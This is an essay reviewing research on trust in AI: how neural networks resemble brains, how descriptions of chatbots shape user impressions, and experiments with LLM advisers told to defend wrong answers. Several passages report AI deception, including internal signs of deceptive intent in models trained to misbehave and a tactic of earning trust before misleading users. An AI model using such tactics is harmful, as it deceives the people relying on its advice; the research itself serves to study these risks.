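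A trust game measures behavior, but how much someone sends depends on their willingness to gamble and on their guess about what a program will do with points it has no use for. The game tests whether people expect the chatbot to be generous, and someone might reasonably expect nothing back from it while believing what it says about history. Schimmelpfennig and colleagues' null result is therefore stronger evidence about trust in a chatbot's goodwill than about belief in its statements. They asked whether people trusted its information to be correct, but did not test whether people would believe false information from it.

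Advice-taking is closer to what matters for deception, but people also follow advice for reasons unrelated to the adviser, such as being tired or not knowing the answer. Carter and colleagues could at least tell whether students followed the right advice, because SAM was wrong half the time, although nobody designed its errors to deceive or persuade. Their data also show when questionnaires can substitute for measuring behavior. Among students who heard the informative voice, those who reported more trust in SAM were also better at telling its good advice from bad, with a correlation of 0.57. Among students who heard the random intonation, the correlation was zero, so asking them how much they trusted SAM would not have identified those who were worst at spotting its mistakes.

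## How artificial neural networks resemble brains and where they differ

The experiments on trust changed a chatbot's manner, voice or picture but not the underlying program. Some versions of the claim about deception hold that the program itself matters, and that AI systems mislead people partly because they work like brains. Chatbots run on artificial neural networks, which are programs made of simple numerical units whose connection strengths are adjusted by training. These networks take their name and some of their design from neuroscience, and their activity can help predict brain activity. But the similarity is looser than the name suggests, and it isn't obvious how it would affect a user who sees only text.

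### From nerve cells to language models

The analogy between artificial neural networks and brains dates from 1943, when *A Logical Calculus of the Ideas Immanent in Nervous Activity*, by the neurophysiologist Warren McCulloch and the logician Walter Pitts, described nerve cells as switches. Each cell was either on or off, and it turned on when enough of the cells feeding into it were on. A cell with two inputs computes "and" if it needs both to be on, and "or" if it needs only one. McCulloch and Pitts showed that networks of such cells could compute any expression in elementary logic. They gave no practical rule for learning the connections, so someone had to choose them.

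In the late 1950s the psychologist Frank Rosenblatt supplied such a rule. His perceptron compared its answer with the right one and adjusted its connections after each mistake. Rosenblatt presented it as a model of how the brain stores information. By 1958 it had only learned to tell cards marked on the left from cards marked on the right, but the New York Times reported that year that the US Navy, which funded the work, expected a machine that would walk, talk and "be conscious of its existence".

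Neuroscience influenced the design of artificial networks most directly in vision. Around 1960 David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel recorded from single cells in the visual cortex of cats. Some cells, which they called simple, responded to a bar of light at a particular angle in a particular place. Others, called complex, responded to a bar at a particular angle anywhere within a small area, and Hubel and Wiesel suggested that each complex cell combines signals from several simple ones. Kunihiko Fukushima copied this arrangement in his neocognitron (1980). It alternated layers that detect a feature in one place with layers that respond if the feature appears anywhere nearby, so it could recognize a handwritten character that had moved or changed shape a little. The convolutional networks behind much of modern image recognition have the same basic layout.

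LLMs use a different design, the transformer, which researchers at Google introduced in 2017 for machine translation. In an LLM, the transformer represents each word by drawing on the words before it, weighting some more than others. Its inventors did not model it on a brain circuit, but neuroscientists have since looked for one that matches. *The neuroscience of transformers* proposes that a layer of a network corresponds to a small module within the cortex, and calls the usual practice of equating a layer with an entire cortical area "a drastic simplification".

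### One unit and one cell

The basic unit has changed little since Rosenblatt. It multiplies each input *x* by a weight *w*, adds the results together with a constant *b*, called the bias, and passes the sum through a function *f*:

y = f(Σ wᵢxᵢ + b)

Suppose a unit has inputs of 1, 0.5 and 2, weights of 0.8, −0.4 and 0.3, and a bias of −0.5. The sum is

0.8 × 1 − 0.4 × 0.5 + 0.3 × 2 − 0.5 = 0.7

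A common choice of *f* leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero, so the output is 0.7. If the second input rises from 0.5 to 3, the sum falls to −0.3 and the output is 0.

A living neuron also combines many inputs, some that excite it and others that inhibit it, and learning changes the strength of its connections. The formula leaves out most other features of a neuron. A neuron sends out spikes, which are electrical pulses that last about a millisecond. Two inputs may set off a spike if they arrive together but not if they arrive some milliseconds apart. Inputs arrive on branches called dendrites, where neighboring inputs can amplify each other, whereas the formula adds up each input's contribution independently. Chemicals such as dopamine can also change how a neuron responds for seconds or longer.

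*Single Cortical Neurons as Deep Artificial Neural Networks* (Beniaguev, Segev and London, 2020) estimates how many artificial units it takes to make up for these omissions. The researchers trained networks to reproduce the output of one pyramidal cell, a common type of large neuron in the cortex, from the signals arriving at its synapses. In their preprint, this took seven layers. A forum post, *Cortical neurons are well approximated by a deep neural network*, quotes the version published in 2021 as giving a range of five to eight layers, and adds that 256 units per layer worked best. At 256 units per layer, reproducing a single cell takes roughly 1,300 to 2,000 units.

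The target was a detailed computer simulation of a neuron, so the figure depends on how accurate the simulation is. Another kind of model might also need fewer parts. Still, the result is a good reason not to count one artificial unit as one neuron. It doesn't show that brains can compute things artificial networks can't, since a network of ordinary units imitated the simulated cell.

### Learning by backpropagation

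Rosenblatt's learning rule worked for a single layer of adjustable connections. Networks with many layers usually learn by backpropagation, which David Rumelhart, Geoffrey Hinton and Ronald Williams popularized in 1986. A simple example is a network with two connections in a row and no biases or function *f*. The input is 1, the first weight is 0.5 and the second is 2, so the output is 1 × 0.5 × 2 = 1. Suppose the right answer is 1.5.

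1. Run the network forward and compare. The output is 0.5 too low.
2. Work backward to find how strongly each weight affects the output. The second weight multiplies a signal of 0.5, so raising it by a small amount raises the output by half that amount. Raising the first weight raises the output by twice the amount, because the second connection doubles whatever reaches it.
3. Change each weight by the error times its effect, scaled down to keep the steps small. With a scale of 0.1, the second weight rises by 0.1 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.025 and the first by 0.1 × 0.5 × 2 = 0.1.
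4. Repeat. The output is now 1 × 0.6 × 2.025 = 1.215, which is closer to 1.5.

Developers train an LLM with a procedure that adjusts billions of weights so that the model better predicts the word that actually came next in a text.

Francis Crick argued in *The recent excitement about neural networks* (1989) that the brain is unlikely to learn by backpropagation. Nerve fibers carry signals in one direction, and nobody knew of a mechanism that could send precise error signals back along them quickly enough. A second set of neurons could carry the errors, but its connections would need to match the strengths of the first set, because the correction to an earlier weight depends on the weights after it. There is no obvious way for a synapse to receive information about the strength of synapses further along.

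Lillicrap, Santoro and colleagues (2020) replied in *Backpropagation and the brain* that the brain could approximate backpropagation. The cortex has many feedback connections from later areas to earlier ones. In their proposal, feedback shifts the activity of earlier neurons towards values that would have given a better result, and each neuron's synapses change according to that shift. The shift is available at the neuron itself, so no separate error signal is needed. The feedback connections also may not need to match the forward connections in strength. In simulations, networks learned even when the feedback ran through fixed random connections, because the forward connections gradually aligned with them.

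This weakens Crick's objection by describing something a brain could plausibly do. There is still little direct evidence that brains do it, so it is unclear whether backpropagation is a similarity or a difference.

### Predicting brain activity from a language model

Brains and LLMs might resemble each other in how they process language even if their parts are different. Researchers usually test this by checking whether activity in a model predicts activity in a brain:

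1. People read or listen to a text while a scanner or implanted electrodes record their brain activity.
2. The researchers feed the same text to an LLM and record the activity of one of its layers.
3. On part of the text, they fit a regression, which predicts the activity at each recorded spot in the brain as a weighted sum of the model's activity.
4. They apply the regression to the rest of the text and correlate its predictions with the recordings.
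5. They divide the correlation by a noise ceiling, an estimate of the best correlation any model could reach with such noisy recordings.

The final score can sound more impressive than it is, because a model can score high while explaining little of the variation in the brain recordings. If the correlation is 0.32 and the noise ceiling is 0.40, the score is 0.32 / 0.40 = 0.8. But the share of variance explained is the square of the correlation, so the model accounts for only about 10% of the variation (0.32² ≈ 0.10). Even a perfect model could account for only 16% (0.40² = 0.16).

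One system can predict another without working the same way. The time on a clock predicts the outdoor temperature fairly well because both vary with the sun's position, but a clock works nothing like the weather.

The most cited study of this kind is *The neural architecture of language* by Schrimpf, Blank and colleagues (2021). *Spurious alignment between large language models and brains* by Hadidi, Feghhi and colleagues (2026) summarizes its findings and then retests them. Schrimpf and colleagues tested how well 43 models predicted three sets of brain recordings. The best model, OpenAI's GPT2-XL (2019), accounted for 100% of the variance that the noise ceiling allowed on one dataset. Models that predicted the next word better also tended to predict brain activity better, which Schrimpf and colleagues took as evidence that the brain understands language partly by predicting it. Even untrained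 models with random weights did surprisingly well, which suggested that the transformer architecture itself might be somewhat brain-like.

In *Shared computational principles for language processing in humans and deep language models*, Goldstein, Zada and colleagues (2022) looked for signs of prediction more directly. Fifty people guessed each word in the transcript of a 30-minute podcast from the ten words before it, and were right 28% of the time. GPT-2's estimates of each word's predictability had a correlation of 0.79 with people's success at guessing it. Nine epilepsy patients with electrodes on their brains then listened to the podcast. Using numerical representations of the words, the researchers could predict the patients' brain activity better than chance up to 800 milliseconds before a word began, which suggests that the brain was anticipating it. GPT-2's representations, which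 depend on context, predicted this activity better than representations that give a word the same numbers in every sentence.

Goldstein and colleagues conclude that brains and language models both predict the next word, register an error when the prediction is wrong and represent words in context, but that their internal mechanisms differ. *Predictive Coding or Just Feature Discovery?* offers another possible explanation for the evidence about prediction. It argues that language models may fit brain data because they pick up many useful features of language, which would not require the brain to share their goal of predicting the next word.

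### Simpler explanations for the scores

In *Deep Problems with Neural Network Models of Human Vision*, Bowers, Malhotra and colleagues (2023) objected more generally that a network can predict brain activity well without relying on the same visual features as the brain. An object's shape, texture and background tend to go together in photographs, so a network that recognizes elephants by their skin could predict brain activity that is a response to their outline. Bowers and colleagues want experiments that vary one feature at a time, to show which feature a network's predictions depend on. They also argue that networks that predict brain activity well fail to reproduce most of what psychologists have found about human vision.

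*What Are Large Language Models Mapping to in the Brain?* (Feghhi, Hadidi and colleagues, 2024) reanalyzed the three datasets that Schrimpf and colleagues had used, focusing on one in which people read short passages in a scanner, one sentence at a time. Brain activity changes slowly, so scans taken close together look similar whatever the person is reading. Schrimpf and colleagues had divided the sentences at random between fitting and testing, so a test sentence often had neighbors from its own passage in the fitting data. Feghhi and colleagues built a model that used only information about which sentences were close together in time, and none about language. Under the random division, it predicted brain activity better than GPT2-XL did.

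When the researchers kept each passage together, GPT2-XL still predicted brain activity but explained just 3.4% of the raw variance. Three simple features (the sentence's position in the passage, its length, and word representations that ignore context) together explained 3.2%. Noise in the scans keeps both numbers low, so the small gap between them matters more than their size. Position and length alone accounted for nearly everything untrained GPT2-XL could predict, which removes most of the reason to think the transformer architecture is inherently brain-like. On another dataset, in which people listened to stories, even the trained model did no better than chance.

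Feghhi and colleagues acknowledge that a larger gap might appear in datasets with more recordings per person. Hadidi and colleagues later retested a wide range of models and found that context-free word representations alone did consistently worse than LLMs. They also stress that many other studies avoid the mistakes they criticize. But in their retest, one-directional transformers, the type used in chatbots, no longer consistently beat recurrent networks, which process text through a running memory. If two different architectures predict brain activity about equally well after training on text, the text is more likely than the architecture to explain the similarity.

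*Cross-lingual brain-language model alignment is robust but challenges hierarchical and computational accounts* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2026) used brain scans of 112 people listening to *The Little Prince* in English, Mandarin or French. Language models predicted activity in overlapping brain areas in all three languages. However, these areas hardly changed from one layer of a model to the next, which counts against the popular idea that successive layers match successive stages of processing in the brain. *Temporal structure of natural language processing in the human brain*, by contrast, reports that the order of a model's layers corresponds to the timing of brain responses. Yang and colleagues' scans took two seconds each, so they could easily have missed differences in timing. They think the models' success in predicting brain activity mostly reflects information about word meaning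 that models and brains share. *Neural Correlates of Language Models Are Specific to Human Language* finds that the correlations between models and brains are specific to models trained on human language.

*Do Language Models Align with Brains?* (Jia, 2026) used much stricter criteria. To count as aligned with the brain, a model had to outperform controls, such as scrambled or random versions of its activity, and reproduce how activity in one brain relates to activity in another. None of the models passed any of the main tests. However, on one of the datasets, people's brains did not reliably pass the second kind of test against each other either, so the models' failure is weaker evidence against alignment than it may seem.

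The evidence that artificial neural networks resemble brains may be stronger for the senses than for language. In *Deep neural networks explain spiking activity in auditory cortex*, Ahmed, Downer and colleagues (2025) recorded from the hearing areas of squirrel monkeys. Networks trained on human speech predicted how the cells responded to speech and to monkey calls, in time windows of 50 milliseconds or less. At some recording sites, the networks explained nearly all of the explainable variation in the responses. But *Only Brains Align with Brains* reports that in vision, even top-ranked networks often miss patterns across brain areas that are stable from person to person.

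### A "global workspace" in Claude

Global workspace theory, an influential account of consciousness, holds that most of what the brain does is automatic and unconscious, and that information becomes conscious when the brain makes it available to many specialized processes at once, so that a person can talk about it, hold it in mind and reason with it. In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, a study carried out at Anthropic and published in July 2026, Gurnee and colleagues looked for something similar in the company's model Claude Sonnet 4.5, without using brain recordings.

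To identify what a language model was ready to put into words, researchers calculated how a small change in each layer's activity would affect the words the model might produce then or later, and averaged the result over a thousand prompts. Averaging separates a general readiness to mention something from an effect that occurs in only one prompt. This gave them a pattern of activity for every word in the model's vocabulary. They use the term "J-space" for the states that can be made by adding a few of these patterns together. The J-space accounts for less than a tenth of the variance in a layer's activity.

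Gurnee and colleagues then altered the J-space to test what it does. While Claude was processing a passage in Spanish, they replaced the pattern for "Spanish" with the one for "French". When asked what language the passage was in, the model answered French, and it gave the country's currency before the euro as the franc instead of the peseta. But when it only had to continue the text, it still wrote in Spanish. Suppressing the J-space more broadly left the model fluent but damaged its multi-step reasoning. Both interventions disrupted the deliberate part of the task while leaving the automatic part intact, much as the theory would predict for a person.

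Stanislas Dehaene and Lionel Naccache, who developed the brain version of global workspace theory, suggested further tests based on experiments with people. One test, described in *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?* (2026), used a passage about croissants, the Louvre and an iron tower. The model had to name either the country the passage implied or a different one. Removing the pattern for "France" from the earlier layers of the workspace hardly affected the model's ability to name France, but made it about five times as likely to fail when it had to name a different country. The theory similarly holds that people need conscious control to hold back an obvious answer.

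Artificial neural networks resemble brains more in what they do than in how they are built. Dehaene and Naccache point out that the brain's workspace depends on self-sustaining loops of activity, whereas a transformer passes signals through its layers in one direction and can feed back into itself only through the words it produces. Claude also has no body, and conversations do not change its long-term connections. Its workspace seems to hold about six coherent ideas at a time, compared with three or four items in most estimates of human working memory. The workspace was not designed into the model but emerged in training, presumably because it is useful.

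This is better evidence of a similarity than most brain scores, because the researchers changed the model's internal activity and observed the effect. But it still comes largely from one company studying its own model. Two scientists wrote a commentary on the work, but the findings support their theory, and they had discussed the work with the researchers before publication. Gurnee and colleagues take no position on whether Claude has subjective experiences. *J-Space*, an independent explainer that reproduced a small example on an open model, concludes that the findings don't settle the question.

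The J-space can contain concepts that the model doesn't mention, which may be the finding most relevant to deception. When the researchers gave Claude fabricated search results, words such as "fake" and "fraud" appeared in the J-space, though not necessarily in the reply. In models deliberately trained to misbehave, the J-space also contained signs of deceptive intent that were not apparent from the text. Users see only the reply, so they can't look for such signs as researchers with access to the network can.

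### How brain-like design could affect users

Users encounter only a chatbot's behavior and other people's descriptions of it, so a brain-like design can make them easier to deceive only by changing one of these. If a neural network and an enormous set of handwritten rules gave exactly the same replies at the same speed and came with the same description, nobody talking to them could be more easily deceived by the neural network. People became emotionally involved with ELIZA even though it was a small set of handwritten rules.

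Architecture affects behavior, since no set of handwritten rules has ever conversed as well as an LLM. The important feature here is the network's ability to learn from huge amounts of text, which presumably doesn't require it to resemble a brain. *Language models resemble more than just language cortex* reports that the correlation between models and the brain's language areas peaks fairly early in training, but the models keep getting better at their tasks after that. If so, much of the improvement happens without any increase in this kind of similarity to the brain.

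A simpler explanation for chatbots' human manner is that LLMs pick it up from text that people wrote. Developers then train the models further to act as helpful assistants. Dehaene and Naccache mention a language model trained only on written records of chess games, which formed an internal map of the board. It was also a neural network, but nothing in its training taught it to express sympathy. This difference is easier to explain if human-like talk comes from the training text than if it comes from brain-like design.

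A company can advertise a "neural" assistant that "thinks", whether or not that description is accurate, and a customer may infer that it understands her. Researchers can test this by changing the description while keeping the chatbot the same. The chatbot can also describe itself, but its account is unreliable. Dehaene and Naccache cite earlier work in which a model's explanation of how it had added two numbers had little to do with how it had actually done so. A user who asks a chatbot how it works may therefore get a plausible, human-sounding answer that is false.

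Whether some of a user's beliefs about an AI system are false depends on how the system works inside. If Gurnee and colleagues are right, a user who thinks that Claude holds an idea in mind while writing about something else is less mistaken than she would have been about ELIZA. Whether she would also be right to think Claude conscious is much more disputed. The comparison with brains has no bearing on whether a statement about the world is false, because a wrong train time is wrong whatever kind of program produced it.

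## How descriptions of AI as a brain or a person affect users

People usually hear about a chatbot before they use it, perhaps from an advertisement or a news story. Experiments that changed only the system's description show that descriptions can affect how caring, capable or trustworthy the system seems, though its behavior limits this effect. These experiments measured impressions, intentions and how much people disclosed, but did not test whether anyone accepted false advice. Most compared the system to a person or varied its technical name. The evidence on describing AI as a brain is less direct and comes mainly from research on how people judge explanations in psychology.

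### One chatbot, three introductions

In *Influencing human–AI interaction by priming beliefs about AI can increase perceived trustworthiness*, Pataranutaporn, Liu and colleagues (2023) had 310 people try a chatbot for mental health support and decide whether they would recommend it to a friend. The researchers told one group that the chatbot had no motives, another that it cared about their well-being, and a third that it had malicious intentions and would try to deceive them. About half the participants talked to a chatbot based on GPT-3, a language model OpenAI released in 2020, and the rest to a version of ELIZA.

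The table shows the average ratings of the GPT-3 chatbot on a seven-point scale.

| Rating | Told "no motives" | Told "manipulative" | Told "caring" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trustworthy | 4.59 | 3.81 | 5.13 |
| Empathetic | 4.15 | 3.88 | 5.24 |
| Effective at giving mental health advice | 3.65 | 3.58 | 4.52 |
| Seemed human | 3.22 | 3.31 | 3.98 |

The introductions significantly affected the first three ratings but not the last. Trust differed most clearly between people who heard praise and people who heard a warning. The trust gap between "caring" and the neutral introduction, "no motives", was 0.54 points. With roughly 53 people in each group, that is only about 1.6 standard errors, so it could be chance. For empathy, the same gap was 1.09 points, or about three standard errors. Calling a chatbot caring therefore made it seem more empathetic than a neutral introduction did, but it is less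 certain that it made the chatbot seem more trustworthy.

The introductions made no difference to trust in ELIZA, which scored about 2 out of 7 in all three groups. Participants found it extremely repetitive and said that it often made no sense. A kind description apparently doesn't make people trust a chatbot that is obviously incompetent, which fits the earlier finding that perceived competence matters most for trust. The result also suggests that descriptions have more influence now that chatbots rarely produce nonsense, although a comparison of two systems is weak evidence for a trend.

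People believed praise of a chatbot more readily than a warning about it. According to MIT News' *Is AI in the eye of the beholder?*, 88% of people told that the chatbot was caring believed it, compared with 44% of those told that it was manipulative. Liu suggests that the warning prompted people to form their own opinion. If this holds outside the laboratory, companies can convince users that a chatbot is caring more easily than critics can convince them that it is manipulative.

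MIT News also reports a feedback loop, in which people who thought the chatbot was caring wrote to it more positively and got more positive replies. The study's supplementary data support a negative loop better than this positive one. Among people who thought the GPT-3 chatbot was manipulative, both their messages and its replies became more negative over time on both sentiment measures. Among people who thought it was caring, their messages showed no trend, and its replies became slightly more positive, but the change was statistically significant on only one measure. The researchers grouped people by what they concluded after talking to the chatbot, so a bad conversation may have led people to think it was manipulative.

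### The cost of promising too much

Describing a system as highly capable can backfire. In *Conceptual Metaphors Impact Perceptions of Human-AI Collaboration*, Khadpe, Krishna and colleagues (2020) asked people to plan a trip with what they believed was a travel bot. Hired customer-support workers secretly wrote the bot's replies, without knowing which description each participant had seen. The researchers told each of four groups that the bot was "modeled after" a different character: a trained professional travel assistant (warm and competent), a shrewd travel executive (cold and competent), a toddler (warm and incompetent) or an inexperienced teenager (cold and incompetent). A fifth group got no description.

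After using the bot, people who had expected it to be incompetent were more willing to keep using it than those who had expected it to be competent (an average of 4.25 against 3.42 on a five-point scale). Khadpe and colleagues explain this with contrast theory, which holds that people judge an experience by how far it exceeds or falls short of what they expected. For example, people are impressed when a bot described as a toddler can compare hotel packages, but disappointed when one described as a professional can't answer a question about luggage. Descriptions that suggested warmth made people more willing to cooperate with the bot and led to longer conversations, but did not significantly affect whether people wanted to keep using it.

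The preference for modest descriptions disappeared in a further experiment, in which 80 people read one of the four descriptions without using the bot. Their interest in trying it averaged 2.95 for the competent characters and 1.5 for the incompetent ones. Descriptions that claim competence therefore attract users whom the product may later disappoint.

This disappointment partly protects users from exaggerated claims, but only when they can see the system fall short. A traveler notices when a bot has no answer, but someone who gets a confident, wrong answer about a drug may not notice the error and could keep believing the system is competent. The experiment could not test this because it did not measure trust and the hidden workers performed well throughout. The age of the technology matters less here than in the GPT-3 study because the "bot" performed at a human level, but people's expectations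 of chatbots have probably changed a great deal since 2020.

### "Algorithm" and "artificial intelligence"

The name of a technology can change how people see it. In *Look! It's a Computer Program! It's an Algorithm! It's AI!*, Langer, Hunsicker and colleagues (2021) gave each of 397 people one of ten terms, such as "algorithm", "computer program", "machine learning" or "artificial intelligence", and asked what they associated with it. The researchers measured anthropomorphism with statements such as that the technology "has intentions", and the choice of term explained 14% of the variation. People anthropomorphized "artificial intelligence" more than most of the other terms, and rated it as more competent than "machine learning" or "algorithm". But the term made no significant difference to their judgments of whether the system would do better than a human at 13 tasks, from forecasting the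 weather to diagnosing mental illness.

In a second experiment, 622 people read about a decision at work made by one of six kinds of system or by a human manager. The system or manager, acting alone, either assigned an employee called Chris a machine part to check or evaluated how well he handled customer calls. People trusted the evaluation more when it came from an "algorithm", a "robot" or a "sophisticated statistical model" than when it came from "artificial intelligence". Langer and colleagues describe this as an overall effect, but their regression used the evaluation task as its baseline, so strictly the comparison applies only to that task. When the task was assigning work, people trusted the statistical model least of the six systems.

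People trusted "artificial intelligence" to evaluate an employee less than they trusted systems described by several other terms, even though they readily anthropomorphized it. This does not fit well with the idea that human-sounding terms win trust simply by making a machine seem like a person. However, the study measured trust with a single question about an imaginary decision, and terminology had no effect on a seven-question scale of procedural justice. None of the ten terms referred to the brain, and the study predates ChatGPT, which has given many people a more concrete idea of "AI" than they had in 2021.

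### A chatbot called Sam

A company or a fraudster could go further and introduce a chatbot as a human. In *Knowledge cues to human origins facilitate self-disclosure during interactions with chatbots*, Warren-Smith, Laban and colleagues (2025) had each participant talk to two chatbots, one introduced as a chatbot and the other as a human (further details in Dolan, 2025, *Study finds users disclose more to AI chatbots introduced as human*). The 22 participants met "Chatbot D12" and a supposed research assistant called "Sam" in random order, and both used the same script to ask about subjects such as work, health and social life. Participants wrote more to Sam, found it more comforting and thought it more able to act and feel. But they rated D12 as friendlier and wrote to it more emotionally, and their trust in the two did not differ significantly.

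The researchers gave conflicting accounts of what participants believed. According to the paper's abstract, people talked to Sam with the "false belief" that Sam was human, but Laban told Dolan that almost everyone knew they were still talking to a chatbot. If the abstract is right, participants were deceived about Sam's identity and opened up to what they took for a person. Laban's account makes the result more surprising, because people would have responded to a claim they didn't believe. Both accounts could be partly true if people took Sam for a human at first and became suspicious later. Asking participants at the end of the conversation what they believed could not distinguish those who were never fooled from those who worked it out on the last message.

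With 22 participants, the experiment would probably have missed any difference in trust smaller than about 0.6 standard deviations. Participants talked to "Sam" and "D12" one after the other, so they could have guessed what the researchers were interested in and behaved accordingly. The researchers also changed the name along with the claim to be human, so the name alone might have produced the effect.

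In *AI outperforms humans in establishing interpersonal closeness in emotionally engaging interactions*, Kleinert et al. (2026) found that AI produced more closeness than human partners in emotional exchanges, but only when it was labeled as human. This suggests that people's reluctance to feel close to a machine depends on knowing that it is one. The result is about closeness, which is at most one of the steps towards accepting a falsehood.

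### The appeal of irrelevant neuroscience

Brain language might also mislead people by making a claim sound better explained than it is. In *The Seductive Allure of Neuroscience Explanations* (2008), Deena Weisberg and colleagues asked people to rate explanations of psychological findings. One was the "curse of knowledge," the tendency of people who know a fact to overestimate how many others know it. A good explanation was that they have trouble switching to another point of view and project their own knowledge onto others. A bad one was that they make more mistakes when judging what others know, which only restates the finding. Some participants read these explanations with an added remark that brain scans linked the effect to circuits in the frontal lobe. The remark explained nothing, since any mental habit involves some part of the brain.

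People without training in neuroscience, and students taking a course in it, found the explanations more satisfying when they included irrelevant neuroscience, but experts did not. The bad explanations gained most, which narrowed the gap in satisfaction between good and bad ones. In signal detection terms, this looks more like a lower d′ (a reduced ability to tell good from bad) than a general willingness to accept more explanations.

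Later studies support the effect of neuroscience text but not of brain images. In *Seeing Is Believing* (2008), David McCabe and Alan Castel reported that people thought the reasoning in a science article was better when a brain image accompanied it. Robert Michael and colleagues tried to repeat this result ten times, with nearly 2,000 people, in *On the (Non)Persuasive Power of a Brain Image* (2013) and found that the image had little or no effect. In *Superfluous Neuroscience Information Makes Explanations of Psychological Phenomena More Appealing* (2015), Diego Fernandez-Duque and colleagues again found that irrelevant neuroscience in the text made explanations more appealing, and that adding a brain image made no further difference.

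In *The Seductive Allure Is a Reductive Allure* (2016), Emily Hopkins, Weisberg and Jordan Taylor found that people also preferred explanations in other sciences when these included irrelevant information from a more fundamental science, such as chemistry in a biological explanation. The effect may therefore have little to do with brains in particular, and mentioning neurons may make an explanation more appealing because it seems to describe the underlying mechanism.

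A customer who reads that a chatbot "uses a neural network, like the human brain" is in a similar position to Weisberg's participants. The statement sounds like a reason to expect good answers, but it provides no information about whether a particular answer is right. The comparison is limited because the participants rated how satisfying an explanation was and did not decide whether to act on advice. They were also reading about human behavior, to which neuroscience is at least relevant. A customer might find the same language off-putting in a software advertisement.

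### How to test a brain-based description

An experiment could settle much of this by giving everyone the same chatbot, with the same mix of true and false advice, and changing only the description. One group would read that it is "an artificial neural network inspired by the human brain", and another that it is "a statistical program that finds patterns in text". A third group would read a description that is as technical as the first but doesn't mention brains, such as one that names the processors the chatbot runs on. If the brain and processor descriptions had the same effect, technical detail would be the likely cause, as Hopkins and colleagues' results suggest.

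All three descriptions would have to present the system as equally competent. Otherwise, differences between the groups might only reflect people's greater trust in systems they think are competent. The researchers would then compare how much true and false advice each group accepted, to see whether a description made people more willing to follow advice in general or worse at judging it. They should also check that people remembered the description, as Langer and colleagues did with their terms.

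The effect of a single sentence is likely to be small, so the groups would have to be large. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 0.2 standard deviations between two groups, each needs about

n = 2 × (2.8 / 0.2)² = 392 people.

The 2.8 is the sum of 1.96, for the usual 5% significance test, and 0.84, for the 80% chance of success. Three groups would require nearly 1,200 people, more than fifty times as many as talked to Sam and D12.

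### The dispute over brain vocabulary

Critics of brain vocabulary think there is already enough reason to avoid it. Arleen Salles, Kathinka Evers and Michele Farisco argue in *Anthropomorphism in AI* (2020) that AI researchers anthropomorphize their own systems, partly by describing them in terms normally used for minds and brains. They say the public then takes these terms literally, and the researchers themselves may overlook how much the systems differ from brains. Adriana Placani argues in *Anthropomorphism in AI: Hype and Fallacy* (2024) that human terms exaggerate what a system can do and distort moral judgments about it, including whether it deserves trust and who is responsible for what it does.

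In *Anthropomorphising Machines and Computerising Minds* (2024), Luciano Floridi and Anna Nobre describe how AI researchers and neuroscientists have borrowed each other's vocabulary. AI researchers took words such as "learning" and "attention" from the study of minds, while neuroscientists now use computing terms to describe brains as encoding and storing information. As a result, brains and computers can seem alike merely because people use the same words for both.

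Defenders of words like "learn" usually call them technical shorthand. Tom Mitchell's textbook *Machine Learning* (1997) defines learning without mentioning a mind: a program learns from experience if its performance at some task, by some measure, improves with that experience. A spam filter that catches more spam after processing a thousand labeled emails has learned in this sense. Engineers can use the word without imagining that the filter understands the emails, and it is shorter than "adjusting numerical parameters to reduce a measure of error."

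The reply is convincing for engineers, but a customer who has never seen the definition will assume the everyday meaning. The computer scientist Drew McDermott warned in *Artificial Intelligence Meets Natural Stupidity* (1976) that even programmers fool themselves this way. Someone who names part of a program "UNDERSTAND" may assume that it understands. McDermott suggested calling it "G0034" instead and seeing whether anyone could still tell it was related to understanding.

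Some words for AI may mislead the public while others do not, so each has to be tested. Langer and colleagues found that people expected less competence from "machine learning" than from "artificial intelligence" or a "computer", so the word "learning" does not seem to raise expectations much. Avoiding human terms can also mislead people. A user who hears that a chatbot "only predicts the next word" may conclude that it could never talk her into anything. Floridi and Nobre are optimistic that technical words will lose their misleading associations as people understand the technology better, but this does little to protect someone deciding today whether to believe a "neural" financial adviser.

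## How well users detect misleading advice in conversation

Several recent experiments tested how often chatbots can deceive people by instructing LLMs to defend false answers or steer people towards bad choices. The LLMs often succeeded, even with people who had been confident of the right answer. People learned to distrust an adviser that was always wrong, but only when the researchers told them the correct answers.

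### An adviser that is always wrong

*Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with the same basic procedure. Participants first answered 30 two-choice questions, most of them about physics, probability and logic, and said how confident they were in each answer. One question was whether the Earth, shrunk to the size of a billiard ball, would be smoother than the ball. Participants got about half of the questions right.

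Each participant then discussed five of the questions with an adviser, for up to five minutes each, and answered them again. The adviser was usually an LLM instructed to argue for whichever answer the researchers assigned. On the first four questions, it argued for the correct answer every time, half the time or never. Only some participants learned the correct answer after each conversation. On the fifth question, the adviser always disagreed with the participant's original answer, and the researchers counted how many people switched.

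In the first two experiments, the fifth question was one the participant had been unsure about, and the adviser's answer was true for about half of the participants. The third experiment made the adviser's job harder by using the question that the participant had answered correctly with the most confidence (95% on average), so the adviser always defended a false answer. The table shows how many participants adopted the adviser's answer.

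| Fifth question | Feedback on earlier questions | Adviser had been right every time | Right half the time | Never right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Participant was unsure | Yes | 95% | 80% | 61% |
| Participant was unsure | No | 90% | 88% | 89% |
| Participant was sure and correct | Yes | 67% | not tested | 21% |
| Participant was sure and correct | No | 38% | not tested | 48% |

With feedback, people followed an adviser that had been right every time far more often than one that had been wrong all four times. Without feedback, the adviser's record made no detectable difference, since the gap between 38% and 48% could easily be chance. Among people who were unsure, the two advisers were equally persuasive.

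These percentages show how well people adjust their trust to an adviser's record, not how well they tell true claims from false ones. In the third experiment, everything the adviser argued for on the fifth question was false, so the 67% gave up a correct answer they had been almost certain of, on the word of an adviser with a good record. Feedback had made them more vulnerable, since only 38% of those with the same adviser and no feedback gave in. With about 50 people in each group, that gap is around three standard errors. Someone who wanted to deceive a user could exploit this by giving good advice first to build trust, then misleading them on something important.

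Jones and colleagues put more weight on the opposite pattern, in which trust starts high and falls when people see errors. In their fourth experiment, the LLM persuaded 83% of the people who disagreed with it in the first conversation, before it had any record. A good record raised its success rate from 74% to 90% in one comparison, but the increase was no longer clearly significant when the researchers used a larger set of first conversations as the baseline. Both patterns may be real, because if people already follow an adviser nine times out of ten on questions they are unsure about, a good record can make a visible difference only where they would otherwise have resisted.

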